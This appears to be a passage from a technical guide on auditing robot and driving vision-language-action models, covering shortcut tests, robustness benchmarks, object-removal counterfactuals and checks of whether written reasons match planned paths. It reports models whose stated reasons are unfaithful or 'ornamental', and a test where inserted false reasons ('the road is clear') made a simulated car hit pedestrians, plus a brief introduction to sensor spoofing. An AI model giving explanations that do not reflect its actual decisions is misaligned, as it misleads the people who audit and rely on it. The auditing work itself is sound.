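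More data can make shortcuts worse. Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints in a simulated dataset from two to ten, but gave each task its own viewpoint. A small VLA called MiniVLA then never succeeded on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint. When they instead varied the viewpoint independently of the task, shortcuts became weaker in all three models they tested.

They also found a simple fix on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from one camera and another object filmed from a second camera. When they swapped the cameras, π0 succeeded in 20% of attempts. After they added recordings of a third object filmed from both cameras, success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared.

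### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test starts with a scene the machine handles well. The auditor runs it, changes one factor, and runs it again from the same starting state with the same random noise. The auditor should also repeat the unaltered scene with different noise to see how much the machine's action varies when the scene stays the same.

| Change | Correct response | Sign of a fault |
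|---|---|---|
| Target object moves 5 cm | Hand goes 5 cm further | Hand goes to the old place |
| Camera moves | Same movement in the room | Hand misses, or does another task |
| Light or background changes | Same movement | Hand hesitates or goes elsewhere |
| An unrelated object appears | Same movement, unless it is in the way | Hand goes to the new object |
| Instruction has new words but the same meaning | Same movement | Robot stalls or does another task |
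| Instruction names another object | Hand goes to that object | Robot repeats the trained task |

Both success and the change in action matter. A wide gripper may still catch a cup when the hand is two centimetres off, so measuring only success would miss the error. A robot may also take a different path that works just as well, so a change in action alone doesn't show an error. When an object is moved, a useful measure is the distance the hand's target moved divided by the distance the object moved. This ratio should be close to 1, and it is 0 for a policy that goes to a remembered spot.

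Suppose a robot attempts 200 scenes in normal light and again in dim light. It succeeds both times in 150 scenes, only in normal light in 40, only in dim light in 4, and neither time in 6. Its success rate falls from 95% to 77% in dim light. The auditor should review the 44 scenes where the results differ. The 4 scenes where the robot succeeded only in dim light give a rough idea of how often a result flips by chance.

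Failures after a camera move are harder to interpret. A robot with one fixed camera learns which point in the image corresponds to which point on the table. Moving the camera changes that correspondence, so the hand may miss the cup even if the robot never used the viewpoint as a clue to the task. The auditor therefore needs to record what the robot did when it failed.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) use a crossed test in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. They train a model on task A from viewpoint A and task B from viewpoint B, then ask for task A from viewpoint B and the reverse. The *shortcut rate* is the share of these crossed attempts in which the robot attempts the task it learned from that viewpoint instead of the one requested. With the largest gap between viewpoints, the rate was 99% for π0 and 100% for π0.5. It was 0% for the much smaller SmolVLA, trained on the same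 recordings, so the data isn't the only cause. But SmolVLA completed the requested task in only 10% of crossed attempts, so a low shortcut rate doesn't mean that a robot performs the task well.

Auditors with access to the weights can screen for this without running the robot. Gerigk and colleagues take the action activations $h$ at the start of a crossed scene and compare them with two averages from the training scenes, one for scenes with the same task and one for scenes with the same cue:

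$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}$$

A positive $m$ means the activations are closer to the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint gap, $m$ and the shortcut rate had a rank correlation of 0.83.

### LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the LIBERO tasks one factor at a time to build a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. The table shows success rates for three of the models they tested and for a newer one from *PLaW-VLA* (2026).

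| Factor changed | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | PLaW-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8% | 13.8% | 56.4% | 41.5% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 6.0% | 31.9% | 73.5% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 58.8% | 79.5% | 75.7% |
| Light | 8.1% | 85.0% | 88.7% | 93.1% |
| Background | 34.8% | 81.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Sensor noise | 15.2% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 55.2% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 68.9% | 74.2% | 89.9% |
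| Total | 15.6% | 53.6% | 69.6% | 72.7% |

Some of the high scores are misleading. OpenVLA-OFT seems to handle new wording well, but when Fei and colleagues changed the goal from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, its success rate fell almost to zero. The robot still tended to go for the alphabet soup. Its wording score was high largely because its actions depended little on the words. The layout score also combines two different tests, and several models did well with added objects but much worse with a moved target.

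A robot that performs well when the lighting changes may be relying on its wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. An auditor should repeat the lighting test for each camera separately.

The highest published total appears to be 87.8%, reported in *ΔWAM* (2026) for a policy trained to predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. The policy scores 96.2% on new starting poses, but according to the paper, the method doesn't by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

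Its lead over π0.5 is 2.1 points, which puts π0.5 at 85.7%. But *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5, and *MambaAct* (2026) reports 78.7%, probably because the teams fine-tuned it differently. The choice of fine-tuned copy can therefore change the score by more than the difference between the two leading methods. *RoboSeed* (2026) sets a good example by publishing raw counts for a model that scores 80.03% and showing how three tasks with conflicting success labels affect the result. With one attempt at each of 10,030 tasks, chance alone can shift the score by about 0.8 points either way.

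Changing one factor at a time also underestimates how often a robot will fail when several things change together. Suppose a robot always succeeds in the original scene, but succeeds 60% of the time when the camera is moved and 90% when the lighting changes. If the two effects were independent, it would succeed 54% of the time with both changes. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that it consistently succeeded less often than this kind of calculation predicts. After the single-factor tests, an auditor should at least test pairs of changes that are likely to occur together, such as low sun and long shadows.

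### LIBERO-PRO

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticize the LIBERO benchmark for testing robots on their training tasks, with differences in object position too small to see. Their own benchmark makes larger changes. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the target was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place, and π0.5 stopped at about 0.4. In one demonstration, the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

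*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the highest published average, 62.1%. It uses a general reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before each movement. The model learned by trial and error in simulation, without demonstrations. The table compares it with π0.5, whose results Tang and colleagues took from other work. The figures for wording and appearance are calculated from the averages.

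| LIBERO-PRO change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| New wording or object appearance (mean of the two) | about 96% | about 67% |
| Swapped object positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Average of the four changes | 53.3% | 62.1% |

π0.5's average of 53.3% describes none of its results. It almost always succeeds when the practised movement is still right, and usually fails when the movement has to change. That is the pattern we would expect from a policy whose movements are tied to fixed coordinates, as the previous section discussed.

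The reasoning model never saw a demonstration, so it had no recorded movement to repeat. This fits the view that imitation causes much of the problem. The comparison can't prove it, though, because the model is also much larger and reasons at length. With less reasoning, its success on the original tasks falls from 74.4% to 21.9%. Full reasoning takes about four seconds per movement on a fast data-centre chip, which would be far too slow for a car.

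Small differences between LIBERO-PRO scores may be due to chance. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a protocol with 200 attempts for each combination of task set and change, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points.

### Removing objects from driving scenes

An auditor can't easily rearrange a city street, but can edit the recording. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, call their method Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA). They applied it to Alpamayo 1 with 210 front-camera images from nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives:

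1. A detector finds the objects, and a segmentation program outlines each one.
2. An image generator erases one object and fills the gap with plausible background.
3. The model plans several paths for the original image and several for the edited one.
4. The software averages each set of paths and measures the distance between the two averages.

If $\bar p_t$ is the average position at step $t$, the average deviation is

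$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \bar p_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar p_t^{\,\text{original}} \right\rVert$$

The final deviation is the same distance, measured only at the last step. Averaging the paths makes the result steadier, but it can hide a change. If half the paths pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs through the obstacle.

Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Removing a red light moved it further than removing a green one (0.76 metres against 0.23), although the software could identify the colour of only 119 of 531 lights. The averages look sensible, but results for individual objects often don't. For example, a tennis racket was the most influential object in one scene.

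The rankings also changed when Panda and colleagues reran the model with different random seeds. An object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average, in scenes with about 15 objects. Random rankings would vary by seven places or more, so the model's rankings contain some information, but not enough to trust the rank of one object in one scene. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole, but random variation would also bring the path closer in about half of cases.

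It would help to rerun the original image with new seeds, as in any one-factor test, and to erase and refill an empty patch of road. The second control would show how much the editing itself affects the result, which is particularly important here because larger objects had more influence, and removing a larger object also replaces more of the picture.

Panda and colleagues also gave the model unusual inputs. They blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the input didn't show which way anyone was walking. This may be one reason a pedestrian who had already crossed sometimes ranked above one stepping into the car's path.

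### When the edit misleads

An edited image can still contain evidence of the removed object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose red taillight glare remains after the vehicle is edited out. If the self-driving car still brakes, an auditor might conclude that its braking never depended on the vehicle, when it was reacting to the glare. The researchers compared three removal tools on a sample of 100 outputs and rejected scenes with leftover traces or visible damage.

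Damage can cause the opposite error, because the car may slow down for a smear across the lane. Blurred patches can cause the same error in a masking test.

Removing an object from video is harder, because it has to disappear from every frame and other things may need to move differently. If a van brakes and the car behind it brakes too, removing only the van leaves a car braking for no reason. *VOID* (2026) describes a tool that tries to correct these knock-on effects. In a study, 25 participants preferred its videos to those of other tools 64.8% of the time. The other tools often left part of an object behind or deformed its surroundings.

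The best check on an edited image is a real photograph of the same scene without the object. *ObjectDrop* (2024) used 2,500 pairs of photographs, taken with and without an object, to train a removal tool. An auditor could take similar pairs on a test track with a dummy pedestrian, then edit the dummy out of the first photograph. If the car plans the same path for the edited image and for the real photograph of the empty road, the editing tool is probably good enough for that kind of scene.

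### Ignoring a pedestrian or rightly doing nothing

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and plans to carry on past a pedestrian standing on the kerb 30 metres ahead. When the auditor removes the pedestrian, the planned path changes by 0.12 metres. Repeated runs of the original scene differ by 0.10 metres, so the removal has no measurable effect. Either the car ignores pedestrians, or it takes them into account and correctly does nothing about one who is waiting.

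To tell these apart, the auditor needs a scene where doing nothing would be wrong. The table shows how far two hypothetical cars plan to travel in the next 6.4 seconds.

| Scene | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the kerb | 64 m | 64 m |
| Pedestrian removed | 64 m | 64 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, 30 m ahead | 20 m | 64 m |
| Shadow of the same size in the lane | 64 m | 64 m |

Car A stops for the pedestrian and ignores the shadow, so it was probably correct not to respond to the pedestrian on the kerb. Car B has a dangerous fault, and a probe can help show whether the fault is in detection or a later stage.

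The test shows that Car A responds to a pedestrian in the lane, but not that it registered the pedestrian on the kerb. To establish that, the auditor would also need the probe. The scene should contain no other reason to stop, because a red light, for example, would make both cars brake and hide the difference between them.

Panda and colleagues tried to make a similar distinction using activations alone. They compared how much each removal changed the last token before the action expert with how much it changed the path's accuracy. They classed 16.9% of removals as "decoupled", meaning that the token changed but the path's accuracy stayed about the same.

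That percentage is a poor estimate of how often this happens. They split both measures at their medians, so half of the removals had to count as noticed, however small the changes. A path can also move without getting closer to or further from the human driver's, so measuring changes in accuracy can miss changes in action.

The internal measurements may contain an error. In the image encoder, the reported change at the removed object's position was about $-10^{-7}$. The change is measured as one minus a cosine similarity, which can't be negative, so this value is rounding error around zero. If the encoder produced the same output for a bus and an empty road, the rest of the network would receive no information that the bus had been removed.

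### Can training remove the shortcut?

The most direct remedy is to train on the changes that cause failures. Fei and colleagues trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations, which raised its success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Because this training covers the same kinds of change as the test, the auditor needs to test the model on other kinds.

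In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to make the policy's internal signals independent of appearance. They train one encoder to give the same output for a clip regardless of viewpoint or lighting, and another to pick up only the viewpoint and lighting. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few frames and bases its movement partly on that prediction.

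The method succeeds in 69.1% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with changes to the camera, lighting, background or sensor noise, 11.4 points above the best baseline. But the baselines had no wrist camera, and OpenVLA-OFT with one averages 78.6% on the same four factors in Fei and colleagues' results. Over all seven factors, the method scores 50.8%, below the 55.8% of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera. The method's success rate with reworded instructions is only 2.9%.

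It works much better as a remedy for a specific shortcut. In a crossed test like the one described above, it cut the shortcut rate from 73% to 5% and raised the success rate from 0% to 58%. The extra variety alone doesn't explain the improvement, because an ordinary policy trained on the same altered images still had a shortcut rate of 69%. The prediction step doesn't seem to explain it either, since the method without that step had a shortcut rate of 3% and a success rate of 62%, although it did worse on the familiar pairings. The main benefit seems to come from separating the task from its appearance.

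Gerigk and colleagues' remedy is *task scrubbing*. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the image tokens, while the part of the network that produces those tokens learns to make this difficult. This keeps changing the visual clue, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide than the image, and the policy learns to use it. The table shows the average results in the crossed viewpoint test before and after scrubbing.

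| Model | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Success on familiar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

π0.5's average hides a split between training runs. Scrubbing worked in two of three, while the other kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. An auditor therefore has to test the exact network that will go into the robot, because another copy trained with the same recipe may behave differently. Gerigk and colleagues also tried simply penalising attention to the image. π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%, which is further evidence that attention weights are a poor guide to what the action depends on.

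These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by looking at success on crossed pairs, which a developer who didn't know about the shortcut couldn't do. They also tested only two tasks at a time.

Kim and colleagues' method has a similar limitation, since its developers must decide in advance which kinds of visual change are irrelevant. It seems to generalise a little beyond those changes. In tests on a real arm with cast shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, none of which it had trained on, it succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 64% for an ordinary policy. It doesn't address shortcuts based on the layout of objects or the robot's starting pose.

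Both teams tested their remedies only on robot arms, and neither paper reports LIBERO-PRO results for swapped positions or new tasks, where π0.5 is weakest. Even the reasoning model fails more than 40% of those attempts, so it would fall far short of the 95% success rate in the claim about the soup and the basket.

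## Checking a driving model's stated reasons against its path

Some driving VLAs write a reason, such as "slow for the pedestrian", before they produce a path. Reading that reason could be a quicker way to find out what the path depends on than changing the scene one object at a time, which takes many runs. But an auditor can rely on the reason only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what determined the action.

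Writing the reason first doesn't make it faithful. Alpamayo generates a reason $c$ from its camera images and other inputs, $x$, and then a path $a$ from both:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x)$$

Since the second step also receives $x$, the model could plan the path from the images alone, while the sentence merely describes the same images. In their survey of driving methods, Tang and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalisation and treat it as the core risk of models that describe the scene in words.

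Agreement between a driving model's stated reason and its path is weak evidence that the path depends on the reason. A red light can make the model write "stop" and also make it brake, so the two will match even if neither affects the other. To test for dependence, an auditor has to change the reason while keeping the scene the same.

### Editing the reason

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5 and two other models. AutoVLA outputs its path as tokens in the same sequence as its text, while ORION passes a planning vector from its language model to a separate planner. For each scene, the test works as follows:

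1. The model writes its own reason and produces a path, $a_{\text{self}}$.
2. The researchers edit the reason, keep the images and the random seed the same, and have the model produce a new path, $a_T$.
3. They measure the average distance $D$ between the two paths.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with a harmless paraphrase of the reason, and subtract the result.

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

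Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase matters because a network may react to any change of wording. If a paraphrase moves the path by 0.2 m and stating the opposite decision moves it by 0.8 m, only 0.6 m is due to the change in meaning.

Three of the edits change the decision. A language model rewrites it (turning "nudge right" into "nudge left", for example), a fixed template negates it, or the researchers paste in a decision from another scene. The other two edits replace the text with meaningless filler of the same length or delete it. The table gives the average change in the path, in metres, beyond the paraphrase effect. The last row shows how far the path moves when the cameras are blanked, which serves as a scale for each model.

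| Edit | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 | −0.018 |
| Decision negated | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Filler text | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| No text | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| Cameras blanked | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

The first three columns come from 349 real driving events in an NVIDIA dataset, and ORION's from 799 scenes in another dataset, DriveLM.

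For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moves the path by 0.639 m, about 19% of the 3.28 m shift from blanking the cameras. That ratio is the largest in the study for a change of meaning. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the 19% depends on how much the rewritten reason should change the path, so it doesn't measure the share of the decision that comes from the text. Suppose the original reason is to nudge half a metre left and the rewritten one is to nudge half a metre right. A car that followed the new reason perfectly would move its path by at most 1 m, or 30% of the camera effect. But if the rewrite changes "keep speed" to "stop", a car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² would move its path by about 18 m on average over 6.4 seconds, more than five times the camera effect. The published averages combine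 sideways and speed changes, so 0.639 m could mean that the car followed small nudges closely or that it almost completely ignored instructions to stop. An auditor should compare the path change with the change the edited reason requires, and should also check its direction, since $D$ is the same for an equal move the wrong way.

The "no text" row shows that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason moves the path almost exactly as much as paraphrasing it does. The model apparently finds nearly the same path without the reason, but a false reason can change it. The reason may therefore be redundant in ordinary driving and matter most when it is wrong.

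AutoVLA and ORION, by contrast, change their paths most when the text is missing or meaningless, and much less when it gives a different decision. They seem to need some familiar text in that position, regardless of its content. A test that only deleted the text would have made them look more dependent on their reasons than Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1 is harder to interpret, because it responds to a rewritten decision but hardly at all to a negated or borrowed one. An auditor should use several kinds of edit before drawing a conclusion.

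### Removing the object that the reason names

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They located the object a model had named in its reason, erased it from every camera view, and had the model write a new reason and path. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo 1.5, 164 with Alpamayo 1 and 104 with AutoVLA. In their new reasons, the models never treated the removed object as still there.

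This is good evidence that the sentences respond to what the cameras show, but not that the path follows the sentence, and in some cases it clearly didn't. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often such mismatches occurred.

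### Does the car go the way it says?

A simpler check changes neither the text nor the scene. Manalu and colleagues took the scenes in which a model's stated reason committed it to going left or right, and recorded which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121. Tossing a coin 155 times would usually give between 65 and 90 heads, so Alpamayo 1.5's result is no better than chance.

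However, the check uses only the end of the path, and many of Alpamayo's sideways moves are brief. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset within the lane, and an out-of-lane nudge as a short crossing of the line followed by a return. Suppose the model writes that it will nudge left around a cyclist, and its path moves 0.6 m left by the third second, then comes back and ends 2 cm to the right of where it began. The endpoint check counts this as a contradiction, even though the car nudged left as stated. On a bend, the curve of the road can shift the endpoint by several metres and hide the nudge completely.

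The distances suggest that this happened often. Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 m apart at the median, as we would expect if most of them returned to the middle of the lane. AutoVLA's ended 7.06 m apart, about two lane widths, so many of its moves were probably turns at junctions. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which may determine both the sentence and the turn. The comparison is therefore probably between Alpamayo's nudges and AutoVLA's turns, and the endpoint check undercounts Alpamayo's agreement. The paper doesn't separate the results by manoeuvre, so the size of the undercount is unclear. A fairer check would use each path's largest sideways distance from the lane centre.

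AutoVLA's high score also doesn't show that its path depends on its stated decision. On those same DriveLM scenes, rewriting the decision moved the path only 8% as much as changing the camera input did.

### CausalDriveBench and the question of influence

CausalDriveBench, by Chembu and colleagues, labels objects as active, dormant or distractors and includes 7,285 questions about what causes the car's behaviour, such as whether it would still have gone ahead had the light been red. They tested ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. Cosmos-Reason 2, a general model from NVIDIA, scored highest at 70.6%. Guessing would give about 46%, and four driving models scored below that, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%, although it was built on a Cosmos-Reason model.

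A score well below chance suggests that something besides a lack of knowledge lowered it. Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it, and some models favoured one answer regardless of the question. Alpamayo is trained to write one sentence about its next move, so a quiz may be a poor measure of whether that sentence is sound.

Question scores were also uncorrelated with path accuracy ($r = -0.1$). UniDrive-VLA, for instance, had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship. More importantly, the correlation compares different models, whereas faithfulness concerns the link between text and path within one model. If the models also differed in how precisely they steer, the correlation could be zero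 even if every model's path depended completely on its own text.

A further test gave each model a changed premise in words and compared its new path with a reference path for the changed scene. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34.0%. Alpamayo's path changed appropriately in only 16.8%. But the images still showed the original scene, and a car is not obviously wrong to follow its camera if, for example, the text describes a red light and the camera shows a green one.

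Chembu and colleagues report the most direct evidence on faithfulness in an appendix. They took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and replaced Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason with five others: be cautious, brake in an emergency, accelerate hard, turn left and turn right. If the model followed its reasons, it should have produced five different paths. But the paths stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the camera images, the car's recent motion, or both, and they conclude that the model's reasoning is ornamental.

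### Why one test found an effect and the other didn't

A third study helps explain the disagreement. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in a driving simulator. When the researchers replaced the model's stated reason on an empty street with one about a pedestrian, the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 m on average. A reason about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 m, and a reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m. When they kept inserting the stopped-car reason while the model drove, the car was 20.1 m behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. As a control, they reinserted the model's own text the same way, and the planned path didn't change at all.

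They then placed an obstacle on the road and repeatedly inserted the false reason that the road was clear. Without the inserted text, the model stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the lane in three of four. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Four trials per condition are few, but the pattern suggests that the text has the most influence when the visual evidence is weak.

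If so, we would expect little effect in Chembu and colleagues' scene, which has an open junction, a green light and an accelerating car. The difference in scale also matters, because Manalu and colleagues averaged over hundreds of events, and an average can hide a very uneven effect. If rewriting the decision moved the path by 3.2 m in a fifth of scenes and not at all in the rest, the average would be 0.64 m, but a single scene chosen at random would show no change four times out of five. Chembu and colleagues also judged the result by how far apart the plotted paths spread, while the other two studies measured the change in metres.

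These differences don't explain everything. When Chembu and colleagues hid both the images and the car's motion, the inserted reason was the main source of information left, and Alpamayo 1.5 still didn't respond to it. Perhaps a model missing its main inputs is in such an unusual state that the text has no effect either. The replacement text may also never have reached the action expert, and the appendix describes no check that would rule this out. OpenREAD, another driving model in the test, did respond once its images were hidden, but it has a different design.

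Alpamayo 1.5's path seems to depend modestly on the meaning of its reason, more in some scenes than in others. The simulator results probably exaggerate the effect, because Alpamayo learned from real video and simulated images may give it weaker visual evidence than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits.

An auditor who ranked the models by how often their text agreed with their motion would have wrongly picked ORION as more faithful than Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's text matched its speed changes in at least 74% of cases at every distance the researchers measured, the most consistent record of the three models they tested. But when they took a reason that made ORION plan a shorter path, by 0.437 m on average, and shuffled its words into nonsense, the path still shortened by 0.429 m. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. Alpamayo 1.5's motion often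 agreed less with its text, partly because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for braking.

### NVIDIA's claims and the difference between useful and faithful reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves the model's driving, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, training a model to write about pedestrians may improve how it encodes them, even if it never uses the finished sentence to plan its path.

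Most of NVIDIA's evidence for Alpamayo's reasoning concerns whether it improves driving. *Alpamayo-R1* compares a model trained to write reasons with one of the same size trained only on paths. With reasons, the average error of the best of six paths on difficult scenes fell from 0.994 m to 0.868 m. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share of runs that left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, but that difference could be chance because the margins of error are two to three points.

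The paper also claims that written reasons make the model easier to interpret and could support safety checks while the car drives. Its evidence is a consistency score, based on rules that compare the manoeuvre in the text with the one in the path. NVIDIA raised the score from 0.62 to 0.85 by rewarding consistency during training. When it rewarded only the quality of the reasons, their grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53, so the higher-graded reasons were a worse guide to what the model was about to do.

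A score of 0.85 still measures only agreement, and the training reward used the same kind of rule. The score also comes from a model with half a billion parameters, while the published Alpamayo 1 has ten billion and, according to Manalu and colleagues, never went through this stage of training. Alpamayo 1.5 did, and Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted reasons affected its path three to five times as much as they affected Alpamayo 1's. They attribute the difference to the extra training, which is plausible, but they also report that the newer model has a stronger base network and more training data.

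### Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues argue that checking the decision against the path is too weak, because the rest of the reason could still be wrong. They divide a reason into a scene description, a justification and a decision, and check five links:

- the images and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

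The critic, Pinocchio, is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates the probability that each link is consistent. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of a small sample. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 0.87 on 250 labelled examples.

Pinocchio was then used to train a driving model. If $c_i$ is Pinocchio's probability for link $i$, the reward includes $\sum_i \log c_i$, so one badly broken link lowers the reward sharply. The model also earns reward for staying close to a human driver's path. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The training data came from the United States.

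| Training after imitation | Average path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths only | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching expert reasons | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio gives the most consistent reasons, but its path error is about 4% higher than with rewarding accuracy alone. It scores 3.9 points higher on consistency than the method that rewards matching expert reasons, but only 2.4 points higher on scenes from the United States. That method did better on the two links that depend most on describing the scene correctly. Since Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also graded these results, some of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences.

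The paper's claim about rare events rests on very little data. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. They report that their model responded correctly in both words and path 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo 1.5, but the difference is between about five scenes (7.6%) and three (4.6%). One of Alpamayo's failures is still instructive, because its text said it would yield to the cyclist, but it then steered without slowing down.

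Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could choose its path from the images, then write an explanation that matches, and it would get a perfect score from Pinocchio. Their strict definition of faithfulness rules this out by requiring the images to affect the path only through the written decision. No practical car could meet that standard, because "yield, keep lane" doesn't describe where the lane goes. A more workable standard is that changing the written decision should change the manoeuvre, while the path still follows the road in the images.

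### What an auditor can use a written reason for

A written reason can help show what the network has encoded. If it mentions a cyclist who appears only in the images, the network has probably detected the cyclist, so the reason is evidence much like a positive probe result. The auditor should still check the scene for the cyclist, because the Alpamayo models mentioned things that weren't there in 3% to 21% of cases in Nguyen and colleagues' pedestrian scenarios.

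A model's failure to mention something is much weaker evidence. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a pedestrian in its lane in only about 76% of cases at medium range, and a red light in 51%. Yet in the trials with false reasons, it always stopped for the pedestrian when it wasn't given a false reason. If the text doesn't mention a pedestrian, the model may therefore still have planned its path around one.

When the text contradicts the path, the scene is worth reviewing because at least one of the two is probably wrong. Finding these contradictions automatically takes some work because, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out, reasons often refer to things in the scene, while the path is a list of positions. For example, software has to locate a cyclist before it can tell whether the car is yielding to one. A later section covers making this comparison while the car drives.

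An auditor can't explain an incident from the model's stated reason alone. Suppose a car's log contains "slow for the school bus", but the car drove past the bus. The stated reason suggests that the network detected the bus, which narrows the search, but it doesn't explain why the car drove on. If the car had stopped, the stated reason wouldn't prove that it stopped because of the bus. To find the cause in either case, the auditor would have to rerun the scene with the bus removed, and again with the stated reason edited.

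If the edits do change the path, an auditor can learn more from the model's stated reasons, but the model can also act on a false reason, as it did in the collisions with the pedestrian near the kerb. The auditor should then insert plausible false reasons, especially "the road is clear", in scenes where the hazard is small, distant or partly hidden, and count how often the car fails to respond to the hazard.

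A manufacturer that wants to cite a model's written reasons as safety evidence should run these tests on the network that goes into the car, since results from a teacher model may not hold for the student model trained from it.

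## Testing against spoofed sensors and deceptive objects

The tests described so far assume that the sensors report the scene correctly, but an auditor also needs to know how the machine behaves when something deceives it. *Spoofing* means feeding a sensor false signals so that it reports an object that isn't there or misses a real one. An ordinary object can have the same effect, and a printed pattern can mislead the network even when the sensor works correctly.

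| Cause | What goes wrong | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| False signals, such as an attacker's laser pulses or satellite signals | The sensor's data are false | Other sensors disagree, or the vehicle's position jumps or drifts |
| A real object that misleads a sensor, such as a mirror | The light is genuine, but the sensor works out the wrong position from it | The lidar reports an object, or free space, where a person on the spot would find something else |
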